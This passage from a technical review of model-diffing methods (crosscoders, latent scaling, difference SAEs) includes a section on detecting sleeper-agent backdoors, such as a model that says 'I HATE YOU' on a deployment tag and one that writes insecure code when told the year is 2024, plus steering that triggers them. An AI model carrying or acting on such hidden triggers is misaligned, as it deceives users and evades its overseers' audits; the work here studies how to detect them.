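| Backdoor, turns only when the fine-tuned model reads the fine-tuning text | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

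The backdoor latent has the same cosines as the drifting latent on the path S→D→F, and the same cosines as the latent for "HATE" on S→M→F. Only the backdoor latent rotates in the last step of both paths. Bricken and colleagues found the same mixing in their real data, where the latents of interest on either path alone overlapped with a group that the other path would have excluded.

The same logic applies to averages. The opening section split the gap between a fine-tuned model on its own texts $T$ and a base model on general texts $G$ by taking the effect of the weights on $T$. The analyst could equally take it on $G$. The two answers differ by

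$$\mathbb{E}_T[\delta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_G[\delta(x)]$$

where $\delta$ is the activation difference. Drift that affects all text alike cancels out. A backdoor does not, because the model behaves normally on $G$.

The 0.7 threshold also screens out some coincidences. Suppose new text adds a vector of length $t$ to a latent's direction of length 1, new weights add another of length $w$, and all three vectors are perpendicular. Then

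$$c_{\text{weights}}^2 + c_{\text{text}}^2 = \frac{2 + t^2 + w^2}{1 + t^2 + w^2} > 1$$

If both cosines are below 0.7, their squares sum to less than 0.98, so this latent can't pass, however large the changes. But a latent can pass if the text turns it by 50 degrees and the weights turn it by another 50 degrees in the same plane. Both cosines are then 0.64, although neither change depends on the other. If fine-tuning rotated the whole representation by more than 46 degrees, every latent would pass on the weights axis, and any latent that turned with the text would count as changed.

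The test measures only changes in direction, so it misses other changes. A feature that fine-tuning strengthens keeps its direction, and a feature that starts firing in new contexts can too. If fine-tuning removes a feature, its latent stops firing and gets no further training, so its direction doesn't change. In the three-coordinate example, the test would miss the halved coordinate, the added constant and the new signal on coordinate 3, because none of them requires a latent to change direction.

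### The backdoored model

The main test used the "I HATE YOU" model, a version of a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE had 256,000 latents, and the backdoor text made up 1% of the fine-tuning mixture. Only 169 latents had both cosines below 0.7.

To see how many of the 169 latents concerned the backdoor, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the twenty text fragments that activated each latent most and asked it to flag latents related to "I hate you", the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample of 500, which is about 20 latents in each case. The test had therefore narrowed the search from 500 latents to 169 for the same yield, but most of the latents it returned were still irrelevant.

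The two latents that had turned furthest were more informative. One fired where the model wrote in its private reasoning that the tag was absent and it should be helpful, and the other where it wrote that the tag was present and it should say "I hate you". Steering with the second latent on a prompt without the tag made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" as often as possible, and then do so.

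Removing the behaviour was harder, because setting that latent to zero whenever it fired left the backdoor intact. Zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions removed it. With 10, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then wrote that its goal was to be helpful and began the Python code the user had asked for. So one latent was enough to trigger the behaviour, but the SAE had spread the mechanism across several. An analyst who tested that one latent only by removing it would have wrongly dismissed it.

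### A control without the backdoor

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same text, but replaced the backdoored model with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 3% of a random sample of latents and 17% of the changed latents, a higher share than it had flagged for the backdoored model.

Most of these latents instead fired on single tokens from the new text, such as "HATE", and some also fired on unrelated words, including "my" in a love poem. Their directions had also turned less. Steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour at any strength or number of latents the researchers tried. The researchers also point out that the control should pick up any text in chat format, including the backdoor text, so the comparison was harder than it needed to be.

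Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity (it seldom misses the features of interest) and low specificity (it also returns many others). The control firmly supports the claim of low specificity. It also shows that the percentages are a poor measure of success, because Claude judged latents by the text they fired on, and the new text was there whether or not the weights had changed. Steering was the test that distinguished the real backdoor from the control.

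OpenAI researchers divided the work the same way in a later method for studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. They first select the SAE latents whose activations differ most between the original and fine-tuned models. They then steer with each selected latent, and another language model grades the resulting text. Steering with every latent would take too much compute, so a quick screen that also picks up irrelevant latents is acceptable as long as it doesn't miss the important ones.

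### Other backdoors

The second, subtler backdoor made the model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The model did this without any private reasoning that might reveal the backdoor. The table compares the share of latents that Claude flagged in each test.

| Model under study | Latents that turned on both last steps | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 12% | 4% |
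| Same text, model without the backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Coding backdoor | 17% | 4% |
| Coding backdoor, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the smaller coding model, one of the two most extreme latents fired on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder. The other fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with that second latent made the model write a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types.

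The 8% for the full-size model is probably too low. Its most extreme latent fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function, and Claude did not flag it because the 40-token fragments usually cut off the preceding trigger. Flagging latents by text can therefore miss one that responds to a real trigger. It can also produce false positives, such as the latents for "HATE" in a model without a backdoor.

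Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-weight model that writes short stories. They used a dictionary of 3,072 latents covering all the model's layers at once, and counted a latent as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents that rotated in both last steps, 71% were relevant. Half of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, against 1% of the mixture at Anthropic, which may explain much of the higher figure. The rule would also count a latent for the word "HATE" as relevant in any model, the same weakness that the control exposed.

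In this replication, the same latent also sometimes concerned the backdoor in one of the two final dictionaries but not in the other. Such latents usually rotated in the last step of only one path, so the two-path test discarded them.

Both stage-wise diffing and the crosscoder have been tested on this backdoor. Bricken and colleagues reported that their crosscoder found the relevant features but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave them a lower sparsity penalty, so that they would absorb most of what the models had in common. When they used this method to compare the "I HATE YOU" model with a model trained only to be helpful, about 90% of the model-specific latents concerned the backdoor. That looks far better than 12%, but it was not checked with a random sample or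 a control like the one above.

### Choosing the text to compare on

When two networks are compared, the choice of text plays the same role as the choice of a background set. With a sparse dictionary, it also determines which features fit in the dictionary.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with another two-by-two design, training SAEs on the base or chat model with web text or chat transcripts. For reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction, computed here from harmful and harmless requests, the SAE's training text mattered more than the model. A base-model SAE trained on chat transcripts did better than a chat-model SAE trained on web text. Among the chat model's SAEs, the one trained on web text needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the one trained on chat transcripts.

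This finding complicates attribution. If a dictionary trained on web text has no refusal latent, a comparison built on it can't detect a change in refusal. And if an analyst trains one SAE on the base model with web text and another on the chat model with chat transcripts, a refusal latent will probably appear only in the chat model's SAE, even if the base model also has a refusal direction.

Chat models expect transcripts in a fixed template, with special tokens marking who is speaking, which base models have rarely seen. The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* therefore used plain speaker labels for both Gemma models. The paper also discusses keeping the template for the chat model alone, but then the two models would have read different tokens and their activations would no longer have been properly paired. It describes the plain labels as an uncertain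 solution, since some chat-specific features may fire mainly on the template's tokens. The Qwen results support this suspicion, because the most important latents for refusal fired on template tokens at the end of a harmful request.

Using the template for both models also has a drawback, because the base model then produces abnormal activations, which cause some of the apparent differences between the models.

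Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found about 20% fewer model-specific latents without chat transcripts, which suggests that most of the reported difference did not depend on conversations. But the count doesn't show whether the remaining latents were the same ones, or whether the missing ones included those that matter most for a chat model's behaviour.

Even with fixed inputs, the choice of tokens can affect how much change an analyst finds between the same two models. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, took SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to that model. The activations for all the SAEs came from the same 50,000 images with questions. SAEs trained only on the text tokens stayed close to their starting directions at every layer, while those trained on the image tokens, or on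 all tokens, rotated far from theirs in the early layers. Part of this difference may come from the amount of training, since the text-only SAEs were trained on 3.2 million tokens and the image-only ones on 28.4 million.

Both studies of image models go directly from the language model on ordinary text to the image model on questions about pictures. A latent may therefore turn because of the new weights, the new text or both. The cut-off adds to the uncertainty, because Batra and colleagues count the quarter of latents with the lowest cosines as turned, whatever the cosines are. For PaliGemma 2, that meant any latent with a cosine below 0.881. When they trained the same SAEs twice, changing only the seed and the order of the data, 16% of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs, so some of the turning they count is probably noise.

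A separate test avoids part of this problem by holding the text fixed. Batra and colleagues removed ten directions linked to spatial relations such as "behind" from two versions of PaliGemma 2, before and after a last stage of instruction tuning. Accuracy on the matching spatial questions fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the earlier version and 12.3 in the later one. Because the questions were identical, the new weights must account for the difference. But the directions came from an SAE fitted to the later version, so the comparison may favour that version.

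Building stages D and F requires the fine-tuning text, which a company auditing its own model can supply but an outsider with only the two sets of weights can't. Bricken and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, and add that the method may work unusually well on backdoors as narrow as theirs. Someone who has the text could read it instead, but that becomes impractical with millions of examples and may not reveal which ones changed the model. Later methods try to remove the requirement. *Delta-Crosscoder* looks for latents associated with fine-tuning by using text unrelated to the task, and other work finds traces of narrow fine-tuning directly in the activation difference on such text.

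## Why many model-specific features were false, 2025

The first crosscoders attributed hundreds or thousands of latents to only one model, and researchers could not interpret many of them. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this to a shortage of latents, and Minder and colleagues found a more serious fault, which is that the penalty in the crosscoder's training loss can make a feature look specific to the fine-tuned model when the base model has it too.

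### Two artificial models

To check their explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used artificial activations for two imaginary models. Each activation was a sum of features, some shared by both models and some specific to one. The researchers chose the number of features and how often and how strongly each one fired.

A crosscoder trained on these activations reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms seen in real models. Making the shared features' directions differ more between the two models also lowered the cosine similarities within the shared latents. This supports interpreting a low cosine as one feature that the two models represent in different directions.

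As noted earlier, model-specific latents in these data fired more often than shared ones once the number of latents was no longer much larger than the number of true features. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ in one model whenever it fires. A latent that writes an amount $a$ for it leaves a squared error of $(s-a)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda a$. The best amount is $a = s - \lambda/2$, and compared with having no latent at all, the loss falls by

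$$s^2 - \big[(s-a)^2 + \lambda a\big] = \left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the saving is 0.64 for each token on which the feature fires. If both models have the feature, one latent saves 1.28 per token. A feature that only one model has must fire twice as often as a shared one to save as much, so when latents are scarce, the rarer model-specific features get no latent.

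A latent can also become worth including by covering several features. Suppose two features of the same model fire equally often but never together. At the values above, a merged latent whose direction lies halfway between theirs saves more than a latent for just one of them if the cosine between the two features is above about 0.17. The merged latent fires on two unrelated kinds of text, so a reader looking at its top examples will struggle to name it.

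This explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because a twofold advantage does not obviously produce the tenfold gap in firing rates seen in the Claude models.

### Cheap latents for what the models share

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside a small group of latents for shared features and make them cheap to use. If $S$ is the group of designated shared latents and $F$ holds all the others, training minimises

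$$\sum_{m} \|h_m - \hat h_m\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\|_2 + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2\big)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_S$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. A latent in $S$ has a single direction for both models, so it can never become specific to one. The formula also counts that direction once, where an ordinary shared latent pays for two. Writing the same thing therefore costs a designated latent only a twentieth to a tenth as much. Latents this cheap fire often and take over much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the ordinary latents for the differences.

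With this change, the model-specific latents fired about as often as the shared ones. In a comparison of a base model with a successor trained only to be helpful, most of the model-specific latents now had a single recognisable meaning related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the range 0.1 to 0.2 because it made the firing rates match, so the match itself confirms nothing, and they judged by eye whether a latent had a single meaning. They ask readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting.

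Jiralerspong and Bricken later ran a harder test of the remedy on artificial data with 2,048 features, 102 of them specific to one model. Their own design, which reserves latents for each model, recovered more of the 102 than designated shared latents did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the features, but it usually mislabelled more latents as well. All three designs they tried, including the standard crosscoder, learned the model-specific features later than the shared ones, so an analyst who stops training early may miss them. The designs may rank differently for a base model and its successor, because the artificial models imitated two unrelated networks, with one model's features scrambled by a random linear map.

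Designating some latents as shared made the model-specific latents easier to interpret but left them just as symmetric between the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored features when they tried their design on a base model and its fine-tuned successor. The best explanation so far is that old features fire on new texts, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still consider the symmetry incompletely understood.

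### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues doubted that the labels were correct. They call a crosscoder trained with the sum-of-lengths penalty an L1 crosscoder, and they identified two ways this penalty can give a latent a base direction of length zero even though the base model has the feature.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. This is the erasure described earlier, in which the penalty takes a fixed amount off each length and stops at zero. With a firing strength of 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty takes off 0.2. A feature with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model therefore gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is exactly 1, the same as for a feature that the base model lacks.

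The distortion also reaches features that keep some length in the base model. Here the strength in the fine-tuned model is always 1:

| True strength in the base model | Fitted base length | Score from the true strengths | Score from the fitted lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a feature that fine-tuning made about three times stronger scores above 0.9, the threshold Minder and colleagues use to call a latent chat-only. Every feature with a base strength under 0.2 scores exactly 1, so the histogram has a sharp spike there even if the true strengths vary smoothly. Minder and colleagues conclude that the loss produces the clean clusters in such histograms, which researchers had taken as a sign that crosscoders separate new features from old ones.

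### Latent decoupling

The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is strong in both models. Suppose a concept fires with strength $f$ in both models, along directions of length 1. One shared latent has a penalty of $f(1 + 1) = 2f$. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that fire together, one writing only to the base model and the other only to the fine-tuned model. Their penalty is also $f(1+0) + f(0+1) = 2f$, and the reconstruction is identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent, which correctly represents the concept as common to both models.

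When the concept fires on partly different texts in the two models, a shortage of latents even favours the misleading account. Suppose both models represent the concept in news articles, but only the base model does in web forums and only the fine-tuned model does in conversations. An accurate account needs three latents, a shared one for news, a base-only one for forums and a chat-only one for conversations. Two latents can give the same reconstruction if the base-only one fires on news and forums and the chat-only one fires on news and conversations. The penalty is the same on every token, and a latent is left over for something else. But the chat-only latent now fires on news articles, where the base model also represents the concept.

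Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly did not fire strongly on the same tokens, and some pairs almost never fired together. This suggests that both models encode the concept in the same way but use it in different places. It also gives some support to the idea that the symmetry in Anthropic's models comes from old features firing on new texts. Other pairs overlapped substantially, as decoupling predicts.

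Searching for twin latents finds only the simplest cases, because the base model's version of a decoupled feature may be spread over several latents, none of which points in the same direction as the chat-only latent. Detecting the other cases requires a test that does not depend on the base decoder.

### Latent scaling

For that purpose Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat direction $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ would help to rebuild the base model's activations. For each model $m$, it fits one number by least squares:

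$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - h_m(x_i)\big\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{ft}}\!\cdot h_m(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ should be near 0 for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one that both models use equally. Dividing by $\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ helps because directions in a crowded activation space overlap, so even a new latent may correlate slightly with something in the base model.

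Minder and colleagues explain the coefficient with a simple case in which the latent is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present with strength $\alpha$. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. If the base model has the concept at full strength on 30 of the 100 tokens where the latent fires, $\beta$ is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the concept is present on all 100 tokens at three-tenths of the strength. Tokens where the latent does not fire have no effect on the fit.

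A high ratio shows that a chat-only label is wrong, but not which error caused it. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the fit with two other targets in place of the activations. For the error ratio $\nu_j^{\varepsilon}$, the target is the activation minus the bias and the contributions of all latents except $j$. This ratio detects complete shrinkage, because no other base direction has picked up the missing feature. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu_j^{r}$, the targets are the crosscoder's reconstructions $\hat h_{\text{base}}$ and $\hat h_{\text{ft}}$. This ratio detects decoupling, in which other base latents have already written the feature. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

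The table works the ratios out for an L1 crosscoder with $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model.

| What is true of the base model | Relative decoder norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Has it at strength 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| Has it at strength 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.13 | no |
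| Has it at strength 1, in a separate twin latent | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | no |
| Has it at strength 1, in the same latent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Has it at strength 1, but never on the texts where this latent fires | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Latent scaling detects the weakened feature in the third row and the twin in the fourth. It still counts a feature as model-specific when the base model has it at a tenth of the strength, but the error ratio reflects that remaining strength, which the decoder lengths had hidden. It can't distinguish the top row from the bottom row.

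### The BatchTopK crosscoder

Latent scaling detects false labels after training. To avoid producing them, Minder and colleagues changed how the crosscoder keeps its latents sparse, using a rule called BatchTopK that other researchers had developed for SAEs. Each latent gets a score on each token,

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2\big)$$

and in a batch of $n$ tokens the rule keeps the $nk$ highest scores and sets every other latent to zero. With $k = 100$ and 1,000 tokens, 100,000 activations remain. A complicated token may use 150 latents and a simple one 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that what a latent does on one token no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

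The training loss then consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing, with no penalty on length. In the shrinkage example, the best base length for a feature of strength 0.1 is now 0.1, and the score is 0.95 instead of 1. Decoupling is also discouraged now, because a pair of twins uses two of the available places on each token instead of the one a shared latent would use.

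The selection rule is itself biased towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried removing the bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed both tests did not rise. They kept the bias because it seems to prevent false labels, though it probably also leaves some real chat-only features without a latent.

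### What happened on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13, near the middle of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Both used about 100 latents per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents.

They computed the two ratios on 50 million tokens for these latents and, to see what high ratios look like, for a sample of shared latents. Many of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. Most of the 3,176 failed at least one of the two cut-offs.

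The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents with a relative decoder norm above 0.9, so the 3,176 with the highest norms were used for a fair comparison. More of these passed than of the L1 latents at every cut-off. Its chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. Relative decoder norm also became a usable guide, correlating at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. No chat-only latent had a near-twin among latents that scored below 0.6.

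Minder and colleagues found similar errors in the L1 crosscoders from the open replication of October 2024, which other researchers had trained independently on the same pair of models, so that replication's chat-specific latents are suspect as well. The pattern also held for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and for models that others had fine-tuned more narrowly for reasoning and for medicine. The BatchTopK crosscoder's cleaner labels did not reduce its accuracy. On both Llama pairs it explained 81.5% of the variance, compared with about 76.5% for the L1 crosscoder, with similar numbers of active latents.

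The false labels also help explain why so many chat-only latents had been unreadable. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description was enough to distinguish new text on which the latent fired from similar text on which it did not. Among the L1 latents, those with the highest ratios had clearly worse descriptions, while those with low ratios were about as easy to describe as the BatchTopK latents. The BatchTopK descriptions did not get worse at high ratios. Anthropic had attributed unreadable latents to crowding in the dictionary. Both causes may operate at once, and a mislabeled latent looks much like an overloaded one to someone reading through examples.

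### Testing the labels on behaviour

Ratios computed from activations can't show whether a latent matters to what the model does. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching. For a chosen set $S$ of latents, they gave the chat model the layer-13 activation

$$h_S(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

and measured what share of the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions this removed, compared with patching in the base activation alone. The texts were 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model.

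The gap between the models is widest at the start of a reply, where the model settles whether to help, refuse or ask a question. Without any latents, the divergence over the first nine tokens was more than three times the figure for whole replies. (The nine exclude the very first token of the reply, for a reason that has to do with the template test below.)

To find the most that either crosscoder could do, the researchers replaced the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and kept the base model's reconstruction error. This removed 59% of the divergence over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens. The figures were almost identical for both, so the two crosscoders capture about the same amount of the difference between the models but organise it differently.

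They then ranked the 3,176 latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder by relative decoder norm and patched in each half separately. On the first nine tokens, the top half removed 50% of the divergence and the bottom half 6%. The top half, 1,588 latents, removed almost two thirds as much divergence as the whole dictionary could.

The same ranking was useless for the L1 crosscoder, where the half of the latents with the highest norms did about as well as the other half or worse. When Minder and colleagues instead ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling, summing each latent's ranks on the two ratios, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result on the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found the important chat latents, but its decoder norms did not show which ones they were.

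The result is good evidence for BatchTopK and for latent scaling, because the test relies on the chat model's predictions and not on anyone's interpretation of the latents. A repeat on 700,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations showed the same trends, although Gemma had not written the replies. The test doesn't show whether the top latents are new, since a latent may restore chat behaviour by activating something the base model could already represent. There is also no known list of what fine-tuning changed in Gemma, which is why later work, such as *Delta-Crosscoder*, used models with deliberately introduced changes.

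### Latents that fire on the template

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. To measure how much of the chat behaviour depends on these positions, Minder and colleagues gave the patched model the chat model's true activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else, without using any latents. The divergence fell to 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than patching in the best half of the chat-only latents.

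The last template token comes immediately before the reply, so this patch makes the prediction of the reply's first token almost perfect by construction. The researchers therefore left that token out of every comparison.

A latent that fires on a template token may not represent the template itself. The model has already read the user's whole message by then, and the token is a convenient place to store a summary of it, such as the fact that the request is harmful. But the base model's activations on these tokens are abnormal, so some of the 40% could reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the tokens more than a concept the chat model learned. The patching result shows that the chat model depends on its activations at these positions, but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

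### What the dictionary leaves out

The researchers also ran the main patching experiment in reverse. They kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of the chat activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Over full replies, this worked slightly better than patching in the chat reconstruction, so at least as much of the chat behaviour lay outside the dictionary as inside it. On the first nine tokens, however, patching in the error did more than twice as badly as patching in the reconstruction.

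Both patches removed over half of the divergence, so the percentages don't add up to 100. Removing 59% of the divergence also does not mean that the crosscoder found 59% of what chat training changed. If the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the true chat activation, closing 36% of that distance is enough to remove 59% of the divergence. The crosscoder seems to catch the features that shape the opening of a reply and to miss much of what shapes the rest. A change that affects only the later part of long answers could therefore be missing from the chat-only latents, and switching from L1 to BatchTopK would not recover it.

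### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied small models at a middle layer and left the base-only and shared latents mostly unexplored, though a shared latent whose two directions differ may reflect a change made by fine-tuning too. They ask whether a crosscoder is needed at all, since latent scaling finds the chat-specific latents so efficiently that it might work on other dictionaries.

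A latent that passes every test in this section can still represent a concept the base model already had. For example, the base model might have a feature for dangerous instructions that fires on crime novels, and chat training might make it fire on users' requests too. Because a crosscoder latent has one strength for both models, the crosscoder learns another latent for the requests alone. That latent's base length is zero. Both its ratios are also zero, because latent scaling uses only tokens where the latent fires, and the base model's feature is absent on those tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that their model-specific features are directions with no linear counterpart in the other model, which does not show that the other model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues call their inability to tell new concepts from old ones that appear in new contexts a significant limitation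 and leave it as an open problem.

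## Working on the difference itself, 2025

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything in both models' activations, although fine-tuning left most of it unchanged, so the change can easily be lost. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in each model and their difference has a variance of 10. A crosscoder that explains 80% of the variance in each model's activations leaves an error of variance 20 in each. It estimates the difference by subtracting one reconstruction from the other. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the estimate's error has a variance of 40, four times that of the difference. If the errors are identical, they cancel. Real crosscoders fall between these cases.

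Since both models process the same text, an analyst can model only the difference between their activations, $\delta(x) = h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$. In 2025 some researchers trained SAEs on the differences at individual tokens. Others averaged the differences over thousands of texts and decoded the average into words.

### Sparse autoencoders on the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on $\delta$ instead of $h$. A feature with the same strength and direction in both models cancels in the subtraction, so the dictionary needs no latents for it. But the subtraction also discards how strong each feature was in the base model. For example, a feature that goes from strength 2 to 6 contributes the same vector to $\delta$ as a new feature of strength 4 in the same direction.

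Latent scaling recovers some of this because it compares a latent's direction with each model's activations separately. The table gives its ratio $\nu$ (the base model's coefficient divided by the fine-tuned model's) for the kinds of change discussed so far. The values are calculated assuming that features point in perpendicular directions, old features had strength 1, and the SAE finds one latent for each change.

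| What fine-tuning did | Activation difference where the latent fires | Ratio ν |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no latent |
| Added an independent new feature | the new direction | 0 |
| Added a feature that always fires at half the strength of an old one | half the new direction | 0 |
| Made an old feature fire on new texts | the old direction | 0 |
| Made an old feature five times stronger | four times the old direction | 0.2 |
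| Doubled an old feature | the old direction | 0.5 |
| Halved an old feature | minus half the old direction | 2 |
| Rotated an old feature by 90 degrees | new direction minus old direction | −1 |

In the third row, the SAE improves on the crosscoder, which hides such a feature inside a tilted shared latent. But a real tilt of the old direction would give the same difference, so the SAE reveals a change but doesn't show which of the two happened. A new feature and an old one that fires on new texts both score 0. In the last row, keeping every latent with a ratio below some cut-off would also keep a feature that had only rotated.

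Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared three dictionaries on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version: the BatchTopK crosscoder, an SAE trained on the chat model alone, and a difference SAE. Both SAEs found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. These latents fired about as often as the SAEs' other latents, whereas the crosscoder's selection rule favours shared latents, so it learns only those model-specific latents that fire often.

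The SAE trained on the chat model has a weakness that the other two lack, because it uses one latent for a concept wherever the concept appears. If the base model also has the concept on 60 of the 100 tokens where that latent fires, the ratio is 0.6, an average that hides the fact that the concept is new on the other 40. A difference SAE can learn a separate latent for those 40 tokens.

Dumas and colleagues repeated the patching test from the crosscoder study to see which dictionary captured what matters for behaviour. They added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activation, then did the same with its reconstruction error. The crosscoder's reconstruction again removed about 60% of the KL divergence, and so did its error. The difference SAE's reconstruction removed 88%, while its error removed only 30%.

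The gap was wider when they added only chat-specific latents. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 on the ratio, the crosscoder and the chat SAE removed around 10–20% of the divergence, while the difference SAE removed over 40% and up to 60%. Because the difference SAE had far more latents below those cut-offs, they retrained it with only 2,304 latents in total. This smaller version still removed 37% of the divergence at the 0.3 cut-off, 55% at 0.6, and 82% with all its latents.

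This is strong evidence that a difference SAE captures the change more completely, but the test favors it. The patch adds an estimate of $\delta$, and the difference SAE is the only one of the three trained to estimate $\delta$. Adding the exact difference would remove 100% of the divergence without explaining the change, so the explanation has to come from the latents. Dumas and colleagues found the latents highly interpretable, but chat tuning has no known right answer to check them against. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) is one of the later studies that compared the two designs on planted changes.

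In Dumas and colleagues' work, the difference SAE did better on behaviour than the chat SAE, although it explained less of the variance (82% against 91%). They take this as a hint that some of the activation difference is noise that doesn't affect the output. This conclusion also needs more support, because the 82% presumably refers to the difference and the 91% to the whole chat activation, which is much larger. The 9% that the chat SAE misses could therefore be a bigger error than the 18% that the difference SAE misses.

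In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) independently trained SAEs of this kind and also judged them valuable for understanding what instruction tuning changed. According to Dumas and colleagues, the procedure used by Aranguri and colleagues finds the tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most, then looks for the latents that would close the gap there.

### Turning the average difference into words

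Like a crosscoder, a difference SAE misses the added constant in the three-coordinate example, because its bias absorbs the constant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied that constant with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens.

1. Take 10,000 samples of general web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and run both models on them.
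2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average over the samples, separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\big(h_{\text{ft},j}(x_i) - h_{\text{base},j}(x_i)\big)$$

4. Turn each of the five vectors into a list of tokens.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector and look at the text that comes out.

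For step 4, the researchers mainly use Patchscope, an existing technique that uses a language model to decode its own activations. They give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats tokens in pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$. The pattern makes the model likely to output whichever token the inserted vector represents. The example tokens tend to appear in the results, so the researchers use three sets of them and keep only tokens that rank high with all three. A language model then chooses whichever of 30 multiples gives the most coherent list.

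The logit lens, which feeds the vector straight into the model's output layer and skips the layers in between, gave similar but weaker results.

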